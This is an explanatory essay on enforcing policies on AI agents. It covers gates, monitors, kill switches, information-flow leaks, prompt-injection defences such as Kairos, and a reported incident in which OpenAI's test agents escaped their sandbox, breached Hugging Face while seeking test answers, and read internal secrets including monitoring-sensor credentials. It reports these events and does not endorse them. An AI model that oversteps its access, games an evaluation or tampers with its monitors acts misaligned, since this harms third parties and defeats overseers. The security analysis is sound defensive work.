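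Under some policies, such a moment may never come. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It could always open a new file before closing the previous one, so it would eventually close each file but always have at least one open. A monitor that waited until all the files were closed would wait for ever, even though the program was obeying the policy.

Holding an action back still requires control over it. The outbox works only because emails have to wait there, so it is still a gate, but one that takes longer to decide. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone. The person replying is outside the monitor's control and has to receive the email first. If the agent needs the customer's answer before it can file its copy, the company has to either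 release the email or go without the answer.

A mechanism that can carry out extra actions can prevent a violation without refusing anything. In the delivery example, suppose the mechanism can make the delivery itself. If nothing has arrived by the third tick, it delivers, so the fourth tick breaks no rule even though the mechanism still cannot stop the clock.

Such an action isn't always available. Ligatti and colleagues note that the monitor may lack a secret key that the action requires. Adding an action wouldn't help the company's mechanism anyway, because the policy forbids every post after a read, whatever happens in between.

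### The same results for AI agents

Two works from 2026 restate these results for AI systems. Alglave and Cousot's *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* models an AI system's run as a trace of events. The system controls some events, while others come from users or the outside world. A *safeguard* checks each event the system controls and can suppress it, but cannot suppress the rest.

Their example is an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and finds it ready. Oma then edits a required field. The text the agent works from still includes the successful result, but that result applies to the old draft. The safeguard cannot stop Oma from editing, but it can block the agent from marking the new draft as ready until the agent has checked it again and Oma has confirmed it. The login policy works the same way, with a failure in place of the edit.

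Alglave and Cousot first prove a result about single steps and then extend it to whole runs. A run under the safeguard obeys the policy if three conditions hold:

- Every event the safeguard accepts has passed its checks.
- Every event that passes the checks is one the policy allows.
- The record of each event agrees with what the component that produced it actually did.

The company's mail check could fail the first through a bug, the second through its exception for automatic replies, and the third by checking one draft and sending another. If the agent posts through a script that no safeguard checks, the run is not under the safeguard, so the theorem does not apply to it.

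Engineers therefore have to establish for themselves what the theorem requires. Alglave and Cousot leave it to whoever builds the application to supply the policy and accurate knowledge of the domain.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies a gate in front of an agent's tool calls can enforce. The gate has access to the actions that have taken effect and the one the agent proposes. It can also get answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. For this result, Ray assumes that the answers are always correct. The gate then allows the call, blocks it or replaces it before it takes effect.

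Ray proves that a deterministic gate, one that always gives the same verdict in the same situation, can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly when three conditions hold. The policy must allow at least one trace, it must be a safety property, and the gate must have enough memory to recognise which traces have not yet broken the policy.

One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and a recipient has already received $450 today, the gate allows a transfer of $50 and blocks one of $100. The gate also needs a trusted clock to determine when a new day starts, but it only has to observe the clock.

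These gates are weaker than edit automata. Ray's example is the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate has to allow or block the payment as soon as the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, it cannot take the money back when no confirmation comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the agent would have confirmed. Letting the gate replace one call with another does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

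*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, applies the same kind of test in software. It permits a tool call only if the earlier calls, followed by the new one, could begin a sequence that the policy admits, which is the check on whether τa is still allowed.

A gate that intercepts the forbidden operation has an advantage over a reviewer who must approve a program before it runs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones. The gate avoids this problem because it can refuse the operation when the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict whether the program ever will.

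Ray's theorem assumes that every action the policy covers reaches the gate as a proposal or, in the terms of Basin and colleagues, that all the agent's actions are controllable. If the customer-service agent can still use its script to post without a tool call that passes through the gate, the company again has to refuse every read.

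## What a gate cannot decide because it cannot see

Suppose the company puts every path out of its systems behind a gate, including email, web posts and error reports. The gate can now refuse any message. But if the policy still blocks all messages after the agent reads a record, the agent cannot answer a customer whose record it has just looked up. The company writes a new policy that allows a customer's details to be sent only to that customer.

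To enforce the old policy, the gate only had to record whether a read had happened. The new policy depends on who is using an email address. At 10:01 the agent asks to send an order summary to an address that isn't in the customer's record. The customer may have written from a new account, or a stranger may be posing as the customer. The tool call is identical in both cases, so the gate can stop the email but has no information to determine whether it should.

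A mechanism needs both the power to refuse an action and the facts to judge it:

| | It has the facts | It lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|
| **It can refuse the action** | The agent tries to email one customer's details to another customer's address. The gate finds that address in the other customer's record and refuses. | The agent tries to email a customer's details to a new address. The gate cannot tell the customer from an impostor. |
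| **It cannot refuse the action** | Before the company gates the web script, the agent posts a record to a public page. The alert program recognises it, but the record is already out. | Before the company gates error reports, one of them carries a record to the software supplier. Nobody logs what error reports contain. |

### Events that look the same

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, a single-author preprint, puts this problem in exact terms. Gallo starts from a complete description of one attempted action: who is acting, on which resource, what led up to it, and what evidence is available. This is an *occurrence*, and Ω is the set of all occurrences. In Definition 19, an observation-based authorisation model M has three parts:

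- **An observation map**, Obs: Ω → Y, which turns each occurrence into what the mechanism's decision actually uses. Y is the set of possible observations.
- **A policy on the observation**, P̄: Y → {0, 1}, where 1 means permit and 0 means refuse. The verdict on an occurrence ω is P̄(Obs(ω)).
- **A transition relation**, Trans ⊆ Ω × Ω, which lists the occurrences that may follow one another. The two propositions below do not use it.

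"Observation-based" here describes the evidence behind a verdict. The "policy on the observation" is the gate's decision rule, which may differ from the policy the company wants to enforce. For the mail gate, Obs might keep the agent's name, the recipient's address, the text and the customer's record. It drops the identity of whoever reads the recipient's mail.

Proposition 10 states that M gives the same verdict to any two occurrences with the same observation. It also states that a model N can give every verdict M can if N is at least as fine as M, meaning that M's observation can be worked out from N's. This is true exactly when any two occurrences that have the same observation under N also have the same observation under M.

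The target T: Ω → {0, 1} gives the verdict the company would want for each occurrence if it knew everything. By Proposition 11, some decision rule on M's observations reproduces T exactly if and only if T assigns the same verdict to any two occurrences for which M's observations are identical.

One direction takes a single line. Suppose a rule T̄ reproduces T, and take two occurrences ω and ω′ with Obs(ω) = Obs(ω′). Then:

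T(ω) = T̄(Obs(ω)) = T̄(Obs(ω′)) = T(ω′)

So T gives them the same verdict. Conversely, if T always gives the same verdict to occurrences that look the same, the gate can give each observation the verdict that T gives to any occurrence that produces it.

The customer with a new address and the impostor produce the same observation, but the company wants different verdicts. Any rule or classifier that uses only this observation, however sophisticated, will either permit both emails and falsely admit the impostor, or refuse both and falsely reject the customer. Only a finer observation can help, though Gallo cautions that a finer model is not necessarily more secure, because the comparison covers only how much information a model has.

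Readers can check the proof themselves, and Gallo presents the result as an application of a standard fact about equivalence classes, so nothing here depends on the preprint's authority.

### Who asked for the action

Gallo is mostly concerned with the request that led to an action, which gates tend to drop. The company's agent serves every customer, so its credentials let it read every record. If Ann asks about her parcel and also about Ben's address, a gate that checks only the agent's credentials will permit both reads. Security engineers call an agent in this position a *confused deputy*: someone with less authority gets it to use its own authority for them.

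In Gallo's model, each step carries the set of privileges that came with the original request. If Cᵢ is the set at step i, then:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

A request's set of permissions can shrink from one step to the next but never grow. Ann's request starts with permission to read Ann's record, so no later step of that request can validly read Ben's record, even though the agent could read it when acting for Ben.

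This covers only what the gate treats as part of Ann's request. To rule out every effect that her request causes, Gallo must also assume complete mediation and *causal attribution*. Causal attribution means that every effect a request triggers reaches the gate as a step of that request.

The shared folder from the nightly report breaks the second assumption. Suppose Ann asks the agent to save a note that changes which records the report includes. At midnight, the reporting program emails Ben's details under its own authority. The gate checks the email but has no information showing that Ann's request caused it. Gallo acknowledges that the preprint's construction cannot trace causes that pass through files, databases, queues or timers. PIC-X, an open-source system that Gallo compares with the model, does not satisfy either assumption by itself.

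### Before the decisive fact arrives

A probabilistic detector might seem to avoid the problem because it only has to score the impostor's email higher than the customer's. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tests when such a detector can work.

The study uses 24 kinds of task for AI agents with simulated tools. Each task comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, which decides whether the agent may take a critical action. In one task, the finance department wants a smaller cloud bill, and the agent finds that stopping a group of machines would be enough. In the forbidden version, the machines' information page says that another team has reserved them and nobody may stop them. The instructions, tools and random seed are the same in both versions.

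The agent may act before it has read the decisive fact or afterwards. Let X be everything in its context before that point. Then:

1. X has the same probability distribution in the allowed version as in the forbidden one, because nothing that differs has entered the context yet.
2. A detector computes its score from X. This is true even of a detector that reads the model's internal activations, because the model computes those from X too.
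3. The score therefore has the same distribution in both versions, so a high score is as likely when the action is allowed as when it is forbidden.

No detector can beat chance under these conditions, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Fayyazi and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Their detector scored 0.48 to 0.51 on violations that came before the decisive fact and 0.77 to 0.95 on those that came after it.

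The detector reads the activations after the agent has reasoned about its next step but before it writes the tool call. On new tasks, across four open-weight models, it flagged 84 to 98% of violations and 7 to 14% of critical actions that were allowed. A language model that read the agent's written reasoning at the same moment did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.944 against the detector's 0.941, so the choice between the two hardly mattered once the fact was in the context.

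The false alarms could still be a burden. Suppose one critical action in a hundred is forbidden, and a detector flags 90% of forbidden actions and 10% of allowed ones. Out of 1,000 critical actions, it flags 9 of the 10 forbidden actions and 99 of the 990 allowed ones, so 11 of every 12 flags interrupt legitimate work.

The bound applies to matched pairs, and real cases differ in more ways. An impostor may write clumsily or press for a quick answer, and a detector can pick up such clues. But an impostor who copies the customer's style removes them.

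A more dependable remedy is to get the missing fact before acting. The gate could hold the 10:01 email, send a code to the phone number in the customer's record, and release the email only when the code comes back. It can then tell the two cases apart unless the impostor also has the customer's phone. The check turns a fact about the outside world into an event in the trace, so the gate can enforce "no details to a new address before a successful check" as an ordinary safety property.

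Fayyazi and colleagues tested a related system. At the first flag, it adjusts the model's activations and makes the model redo the step. At later flags, it asks an approver before the action runs. The approver applies the task's permission rule, so it has the deciding fact even if the agent does not. For one model, Gemma-4, this cut the share of forbidden tasks that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, and the agent completed allowed work as often as before.

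A language model was also tested as the approver, with access only to the transcript. When told to deny unclear requests, it blocked legitimate work. When it could pass unclear requests to a person, it kept the benefit, but the person had to review a quarter of the requests.

### Permissions that do not add up

Sometimes a gate can't decide correctly because it didn't keep a fact it had earlier. Suppose the company lets the agent tell a courier either a customer's street address or the hours when the customer is out, but not both, because together they would help a burglar. The agent emails the address, then emails the hours a few minutes later. A gate that checks each email without a record of the earlier ones permits both.

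The policy depends on the whole trace τa, but this gate checks only the final action a. By Gallo's Proposition 11, the gate cannot enforce the policy exactly, because its input for the 10:05 email is the same whether or not the 10:01 email came before it. It can enforce the policy exactly if it keeps a record of what the courier already has.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested this with an agent that shares information from a calendar. The user's consent limits how much the agent may disclose in total. The researchers ran a Qwen3-30B agent 60 times under each of three conditions:

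| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up what the agent has disclosed | 0 of 60 |

The small drop from 22 to 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard that kept a total blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends on the model as well as the gate.

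### Policies that compare runs

Remembering the whole trace is still not enough for some policies. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant scheduling a team meeting. The user lets it share when they are free but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant proposes ten o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant proposes eleven. The user is free at both times in both runs.

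Each proposal is fine by itself. But the runs differed only in the reason for the busy slot, so that reason changed what the assistant disclosed. A colleague who knew how the assistant behaves could infer the interview from the proposal.

This breaks an *information-flow* policy, a rule about which inputs may influence which outputs. The strictest form, *noninterference*, forbids secret inputs from influencing public outputs at all. Such a policy applies to a set of traces, because a single trace cannot show what would have happened with a different secret. Computer scientists call it a *hyperproperty*, and Schneider's first condition for execution monitors excludes it.

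Pandey and colleagues write their version as follows. A set of runs S complies if, for every two runs t and t′ in S:

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⟹ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and the other non-secret inputs, and hi(t) is the sensitive context. D selects the part of that context the agent may use, such as the times when the user is free in the example. The agent's disclosure is obs(t), and α keeps the part relevant to the policy, such as the proposed time. The formula requires that if two runs agree on everything the agent may use, they also agree on what it discloses.

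They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this policy:

1. Consider a system that produces only the run t. The only pair to compare is t with itself, and t agrees with itself, so the system complies.
2. A monitor that flags t would therefore raise a false alarm on that system.
3. This is true of every run, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm never flags anything.

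The monitor's intelligence makes no difference. Nine language models reviewed the steps of such runs in ten scenarios, three times per scenario. Eight approved every step, and the ninth blocked something in 3 of its 30 trials, close to its rate on harmless runs. All nine blocked an openly forbidden email every time. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 trials and the ninth in 17.

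Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six guardrails for AI agents and rated how many of eight classes of failure each could detect:

| Guardrail | What it observes | Classes it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Per-tool approval | The current action, shown to a person | 0 |
| Task Shield | The action and the user's goal | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels that track where data came from | 3 |
| CaMeL | The flow of data and control, and capabilities | 5 |
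| Fides | Information-flow labels | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | Information-flow labels and the origin of data | 7 |

None of the six compares runs, so they all miss violations like the one in the scheduling example. The seven classes counted for Fides and SAFEFLOW include one that they can detect only with some false alarms. The researchers rated published designs without running the software, so the numbers are upper limits on what each design could detect. The zero for per-tool approval seems too low, since a careful person would surely notice an email to an obviously wrong recipient.

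It is less clear how often agents leak this way. Pandey and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task 80 times and found no leak, which puts the rate below about 4% for that task. Their first analysis reported a leak because a program counted a word in the replies, but the assistant had offered the same times in both conditions.

A company that wants to catch such leaks can accept false alarms, test the agent offline with different secrets, or compare runs during use. For example, it could run the assistant twice with different reasons for the busy slot and release the proposal only if both runs produce the same one. But language models' outputs vary by chance, so a single disagreement proves little. The researchers show that no finite number of runs can determine with certainty, for every possible agent, whether it leaks.

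Prevention may be easier than detection here. If the part of the system that writes the proposal receives only the free times, the reasons cannot influence the proposal, and nobody has to judge the result. But the assistant then cannot put the reasons to good use either, such as by leaving extra time after an interview.

### When the facts are there but the answer is not

A gate can have all the facts and still be unable to decide. Suppose the company can refuse to start one of the agent's scripts but cannot stop the script from posting once it runs. The gate then has to predict from the code whether the script will ever post a customer's record.

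Pérez-Acle assumes a gatekeeper with the full policy, access to the code and unlimited time. One of his example programs, adapted to the company, searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and posts the record if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, says that no such number exists, so the script is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The gate could run the script in isolation for a million steps without detecting a post and still be unable to determine whether it is safe.

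The same trick works with any computation. A script that runs a computation and then posts the record is safe if and only if the computation never ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, so no set of checkable rules can approve all the safe scripts and no unsafe ones.

The gate can at least confirm violations of a prohibition such as "never post a record" by running the script until it posts. Other policies are harder to check, such as one requiring the script to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every script that complies with this policy, and none can confirm every script that violates it. Outputs that have matched so far may differ later. If one run stops producing output, it may have stopped for good, which would reveal the secret, or it may only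 be slow.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider classified enforcement mechanisms by such limits in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). Analysing code before it runs can enforce a policy only if some program can always decide correctly whether code complies. Monitoring code as it runs can enforce more policies, but only those whose violations a program can detect as they happen.

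A time limit makes these questions answerable. If the policy covers only the first T steps, the gate can run the script for T steps and check whether it breaks the policy. But Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some scripts. From simulations of 2.2 million random programs, he also concluded that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. A script that adds up late parcels is unlikely to contain an unsolved problem in number theory, but someone trying to get past the gate can put one there.

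### Refusing more than necessary

A gate that lacks a fact can still be sound if the company accepts some false rejections. Gallo's definitions imply that the best rule for any single decision is to permit an observation only if every occurrence that could have produced it is allowed. A more permissive rule would let through a forbidden occurrence that looks the same to the gate as an allowed one.

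For the company, this means refusing to send a customer's details to any address that isn't in their record, even if the customer has a new address. The original policy, that nothing may leave after a read, was also a rule of this kind. Pandey and colleagues note that a monitor that observes single runs can enforce an information-flow policy by blocking every disclosure once the agent has read something it isn't allowed to use.

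Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what to permit, not what to forbid, also helps when evidence is missing. If a lookup fails, a rule that allows email only to addresses in the customer's record blocks the message, while a rule that allows email to anyone except known fraudsters lets it through. Gallo recommends rules that combine positive conditions with "and" and "or" and avoid "not". With such rules, if the evidence is sound, withholding some of it can never turn a refusal into a permission.

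Conservative rules also help with scripts that nobody can classify. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper can work without a verdict on every program if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It can turn away whatever is not on the list. The company might have staff review a dozen reporting scripts and let the agent run only those. The gate would then refuse the Goldbach script without anyone having to determine whether it is safe.

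A gate fails when the company must admit one request and refuse another that looks the same. Suppose the company has promised to email order details to every customer who writes from a new address. An impostor also writes from a new address, so no rule can keep the promise and refuse the impostor unless the gate receives other information that distinguishes the two.

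## When detection comes early enough to prevent harm

Monitoring seems to prevent harm if an operator can shut the agent down when an alert goes off. An article on RSA Conference's website argues that protection will inevitably fail, so companies should give detection and reaction equal weight. Its example is the theft of 110 million card numbers from Target, a US retailer. If somebody had stopped the intruder before the download, Target would still have had to clean its systems, but it would have avoided more than $150 million in legal settlements and damage to its brand.

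The objection is right that early detection can prevent harm, but this doesn't contradict the proof that a mechanism cannot prevent what it only observes. A *kill switch* is a control that halts an agent or cuts its connections. Suppose an agent carries out a series of actions, the fifth triggers an alert, and the operator's kill switch takes effect just before the ninth. The switch gates the ninth action and all later ones because the agent can no longer carry them out. But the fifth action has already happened, and so have the three the agent carried out while the operator was reacting.

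Whether the alert and switch stop the agent soon enough depends on the policy. The first email after a read breaks the company's policy that nothing may leave, and halting the agent afterwards doesn't change that. If the policy instead allowed up to 5,000 records to leave, the agent would break it only with record 5,001, and the same alert and switch could enforce it if they were fast enough.

The switch also has to meet Anderson's requirements for a gate. If the agent can start a copy of itself on another machine, the operator may halt one copy while the other keeps running.

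### The race to the irreversible step

The security writer Winn Schwartau worked out how fast is fast enough. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented the idea to practitioners, and he published a book on it the next year. His condition for a successful defence is:

P > D + R

P is how long the protection delays an attacker, D is how long the defenders take to detect the attack, and R is how long they take to react. For an AI agent, P is the time from the start of the forbidden behaviour to its first irreversible effect.

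Schwartau applies the formula to a jewellery store. If the alarm takes a second to detect a robbery (D) and the police take two minutes to arrive (R), D + R is 121 seconds. A window that breaks at once gives no protection, so P is 0 and the robbers have the full 121 seconds. If the window withstood three minutes of hammering, the police would have time to arrive.

When P is 0, D + R is the time an intruder has to do damage. Schwartau calls this the *exposure time* and uses it to measure the maximum risk to a network.

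Suppose the customer-service agent starts copying the company's 10,000 customer records to an outside server at 50 a second. The alert goes off after 60 seconds, and an operator cuts the connection 30 seconds later. The agent has then copied for 90 seconds, so 4,500 records are gone and 5,500 are saved. For N records and a copying rate of r:

records lost = the smaller of N and r × (D + R)

The company has prevented more than half the harm, although the leak still happened. It could protect another 1,500 records by making the switch automatic, which would cut R to almost nothing, or by halving the time to detection.

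The result also depends on how fast the agent copies records. At 500 a second, it finishes in 20 seconds, 40 seconds before the alert. Above about 111 a second, the alert and the operator save no records. If the company limited the database to 5 records a second, the same response would limit the loss to 450. But this limit is itself a gate, because the database refuses requests above it.

Slow copying may also defeat the alert, because it may never look unusual enough to raise an alarm. An agent that takes one record a minute needs almost a week to copy them all, which gives the operator plenty of time to respond, but only if something raises the alarm.

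Once the 10:01 email has been sent, no part of it is left to stop. The same is true once an agent has disclosed a password or published a secret, though halting the agent can still prevent the next disclosure.

The response time, R, is easy to underestimate because it usually includes the time people take to act. In February 2014, the co-pilot of Ethiopian Airlines flight 702 hijacked his own plane and told ground control. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss escort because the Swiss Air Force didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

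An automatic switch removes that delay, but it also halts legitimate work at every false alarm. With the detector in the earlier example, where 11 of every 12 flags were false, most shutdowns would be mistakes. A company may reasonably want a person to check each flag first, but then it must count that person's time in R.

### Watching a copy or standing in the path

An *intrusion detection system* typically receives a copy of the network's traffic and raises an alert when something in it looks like an attack, while the original packets travel on. An inline *intrusion prevention system* can use the same rules, but the traffic has to pass through it, so it can drop a packet before the packet reaches its destination.

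A detection system can also make a firewall block the sender. This makes it a kill switch, since the firewall stops later packets but cannot recall those that have already arrived. An inline system can also act too late if an attack takes several packets and only the last one reveals it. Its false alarms are more disruptive because they cut off legitimate connections, while those from a detection system only distract an operator.

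Developers face a similar choice in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building AI agents. They can attach *guardrails*, checks that halt a run when they find a problem. An input guardrail checks the message that starts the run. According to Arcjet, a security vendor comparing the SDK with its own product, this check runs in parallel with the agent by default. According to the SDK's documentation, if the message fails the check, the agent may have used tokens and executed tools by the time the run is cancelled. In blocking mode, the agent doesn't start until the check is complete.

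Suppose a stranger asks for a customer's address. The guardrail takes two seconds to recognise the request as improper, and the agent takes one and a half seconds to look up the address and email it. In parallel mode, the guardrail stops the run half a second after the email is sent. In blocking mode, the agent never reads the request, but every honest customer waits two seconds longer.

OpenAI's guide recommends blocking mode when starting the agent would cost or risk too much, and parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Parallel mode is sensible for an agent that only drafts text, because the company can throw the draft away, but it is a poor default for an agent that can send email.

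An input guardrail checks only the input, even in blocking mode. The SDK also has guardrails that run before individual tool calls, but OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version says these don't cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying patches. A developer who relied on them would have the same gap the company had with its script.

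A check may also fail to run. In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, if an error such as an invalid model name prevents a check from running, the library continues by default as if the check had found nothing. The documentation calls this "fail-safe", though it protects only the agent's availability. Developers have to turn on a "fail-secure" mode to get an error instead.

A parallel check could still prevent the email if the SDK let the model run during the check but held every tool call until the check finished. Customers would then wait only if the agent was ready to call a tool before the check finished.

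### Delay, staging and rollback

Holding tool calls lengthens P, the remaining term in Schwartau's inequality. The company could also lengthen P by keeping every outgoing email in an outbox for ten minutes. If an alert came after one second and an operator took five minutes to respond, the operator could still stop the email.

When a company holds outgoing email for ten minutes, what happens at the end of the delay matters more than its length. If the email then leaves automatically, the company still has only a monitor. The delay gives someone time to intervene, but a compliance officer who reads the log on Friday is still too late. If the email leaves only after someone approves it, the outbox is a gate, even if approval is slow.

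In *staging*, the agent works on a copy. It might correct a thousand customer records in a duplicate of the database, and the company copies the changes to the real database after checking them. With *rollback*, the agent changes the real data, but the company can restore the earlier version. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches in software for AI agents. Some systems take a snapshot before a command with uncertain effects, and others define a compensating action for each tool.

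Rollback lengthens P because a deletion becomes irreversible only when the company can no longer restore the data. Rollback is much less useful against a leak, because the company can ask a stranger to delete an email but can't make them forget what they read.

### Kairos

Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues built, holds an agent's effects until just before they would become irreversible. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and the monitor runs outside it. File changes and network requests must pass through the monitor, whether they come from a tool call or a script the agent wrote.

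In their example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would make the agent much less useful. But if this script is malicious and the monitor allows it, the script stays in the project even if somebody later detects what it does.

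Kairos puts the script in a copy of the project that only the agent can access, and the agent keeps working. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The monitor blocks the transfer and discards the script. An ordinary network gate protects the key here. The delay keeps the script out of the real project and gives the monitor the evidence needed to judge the script.

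For each effect, the monitor goes through three questions:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient of an email, come from a source that the operator trusts?
3. May the recipient have the data it carries?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the effect to what Hempel and colleagues call an *oracle*, which can be a person or another program. They use a language model in their tests. The oracle receives the user's task and the trace so far. It can release or refuse a deferred effect but cannot overrule a refusal by the policy. If the oracle fails to answer, Kairos refuses the effect, unlike OpenAI's library in its default mode.

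Kairos holds file changes by writing them to the agent's copy. It holds requests that would change something elsewhere, such as sending an email, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue. When the oracle decides, Kairos either carries out the held effects or discards them. Ligatti and colleagues studied this kind of suppression and later release with edit automata.

Hempel and colleagues used three sets of simulated tasks to test Kairos against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In one set, AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each attack over several rounds to get past the defence.

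| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% and 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% |

They also tested a strict version on AgentDojo that refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. It stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. So the policy provides the security, while deferral and the oracle restore the agent's usefulness. Because the strict version removed deferral and the oracle together, we can't tell from this comparison how much the waiting contributed. A language model that decided every doubtful effect immediately might have done nearly as well.

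The tests also bypassed the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers connected the monitor to the simulated calls. The figures measure the monitor's decisions but do not show whether an agent could break through the boundary. The researchers ran each configuration once.

Some effects Kairos cannot hold:

- **Requests whose answer the agent needs.** If the agent wants to read a web page, a stand-in reply is useless. Since the page's address can itself carry a secret, Kairos has to decide before sending the request, like any other gate.
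- **Messages to the model's provider.** The agent cannot work without them, so Kairos logs and releases them.
- **The agent's reply to its user.** Hempel and colleagues leave harm from the text itself outside their design.

A hold may also end early, because the prototype holds only one group of effects at a time. When another effect needs holding, it forces a decision on the earlier group. If Kairos discards a file, it also has to tell the agent about the refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the file had been written.

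Holding effects hurts performance in long tasks. When AgentDyn's tasks were under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

Kairos could hold the company's 10:01 email while the agent closed the case and moved on to the next customer, but those later steps would not help the oracle tell the customer from an impostor. Waiting helps when the missing evidence will appear in the trace, as it did with the script, or when somebody uses the time to look for it.

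### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives many of the times to the minute, which is enough to estimate D and R.

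OpenAI had gated the agents' direct connections to the internet. It had also given them access to an internal service that supplied software packages, and they reached the internet through that service. The main events, in UTC, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
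| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of the package service. Staff find that agents have compromised the service and take it offline. |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal data for the first time. |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends. |
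| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the evaluations. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |

The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came more than eight days after the first disclosure at Hugging Face and six days after the attack ended. The alert didn't concern Hugging Face, and OpenAI made the connection only after the two companies compared stolen credentials.

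The response was too slow to protect the 956 secrets. The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the agents read them, but staff began stopping the evaluations almost three hours afterwards. Stopping every evaluation at 12:03 would probably have kept the secrets safe. It is less clear that an automatic switch could have picked out the right evaluation, because OpenAI traced the alert to these evaluations only later.

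The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. An intruder who can interfere with the sensors can lengthen the detection time, D. Schwartau similarly warns about robbers who cut the alarm's connection to the police.

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before anyone's data left Hugging Face, so detection was early enough in principle. The staff who investigated let the evaluation continue, perhaps because it was meant to test hacking. But stopping that one run might not have been enough. On 5 July, OpenAI shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials, but after it restarted the evaluations, agents found another way out within about a day.

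Hugging Face's monitoring software, which used a language model to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion by correlating those signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This was hard because the company had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes, according to Hugging Face, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

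The intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which shortens R.

Hugging Face (2026) compiled its detailed technical timeline only after the events, by reconstructing about 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox.

Vectra AI, which sells detection tools, argues that "detection worked" because both companies caught the activity independently. Hugging Face's response may well have limited the damage. According to the company's account in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. But the agents were looking for answers to those tests and may have had no interest in other customer content, so we can't tell how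 much the response protected. It didn't protect the five datasets, or the four private code repositories that the agents downloaded.

It is also uncertain whether a better gate would have helped. Removing the package service would have closed the path the agents used, and OpenAI has since removed it from that environment. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws in the software around them and gained full control of the machine running their sandbox, so a gate on that machine would not have been tamperproof.

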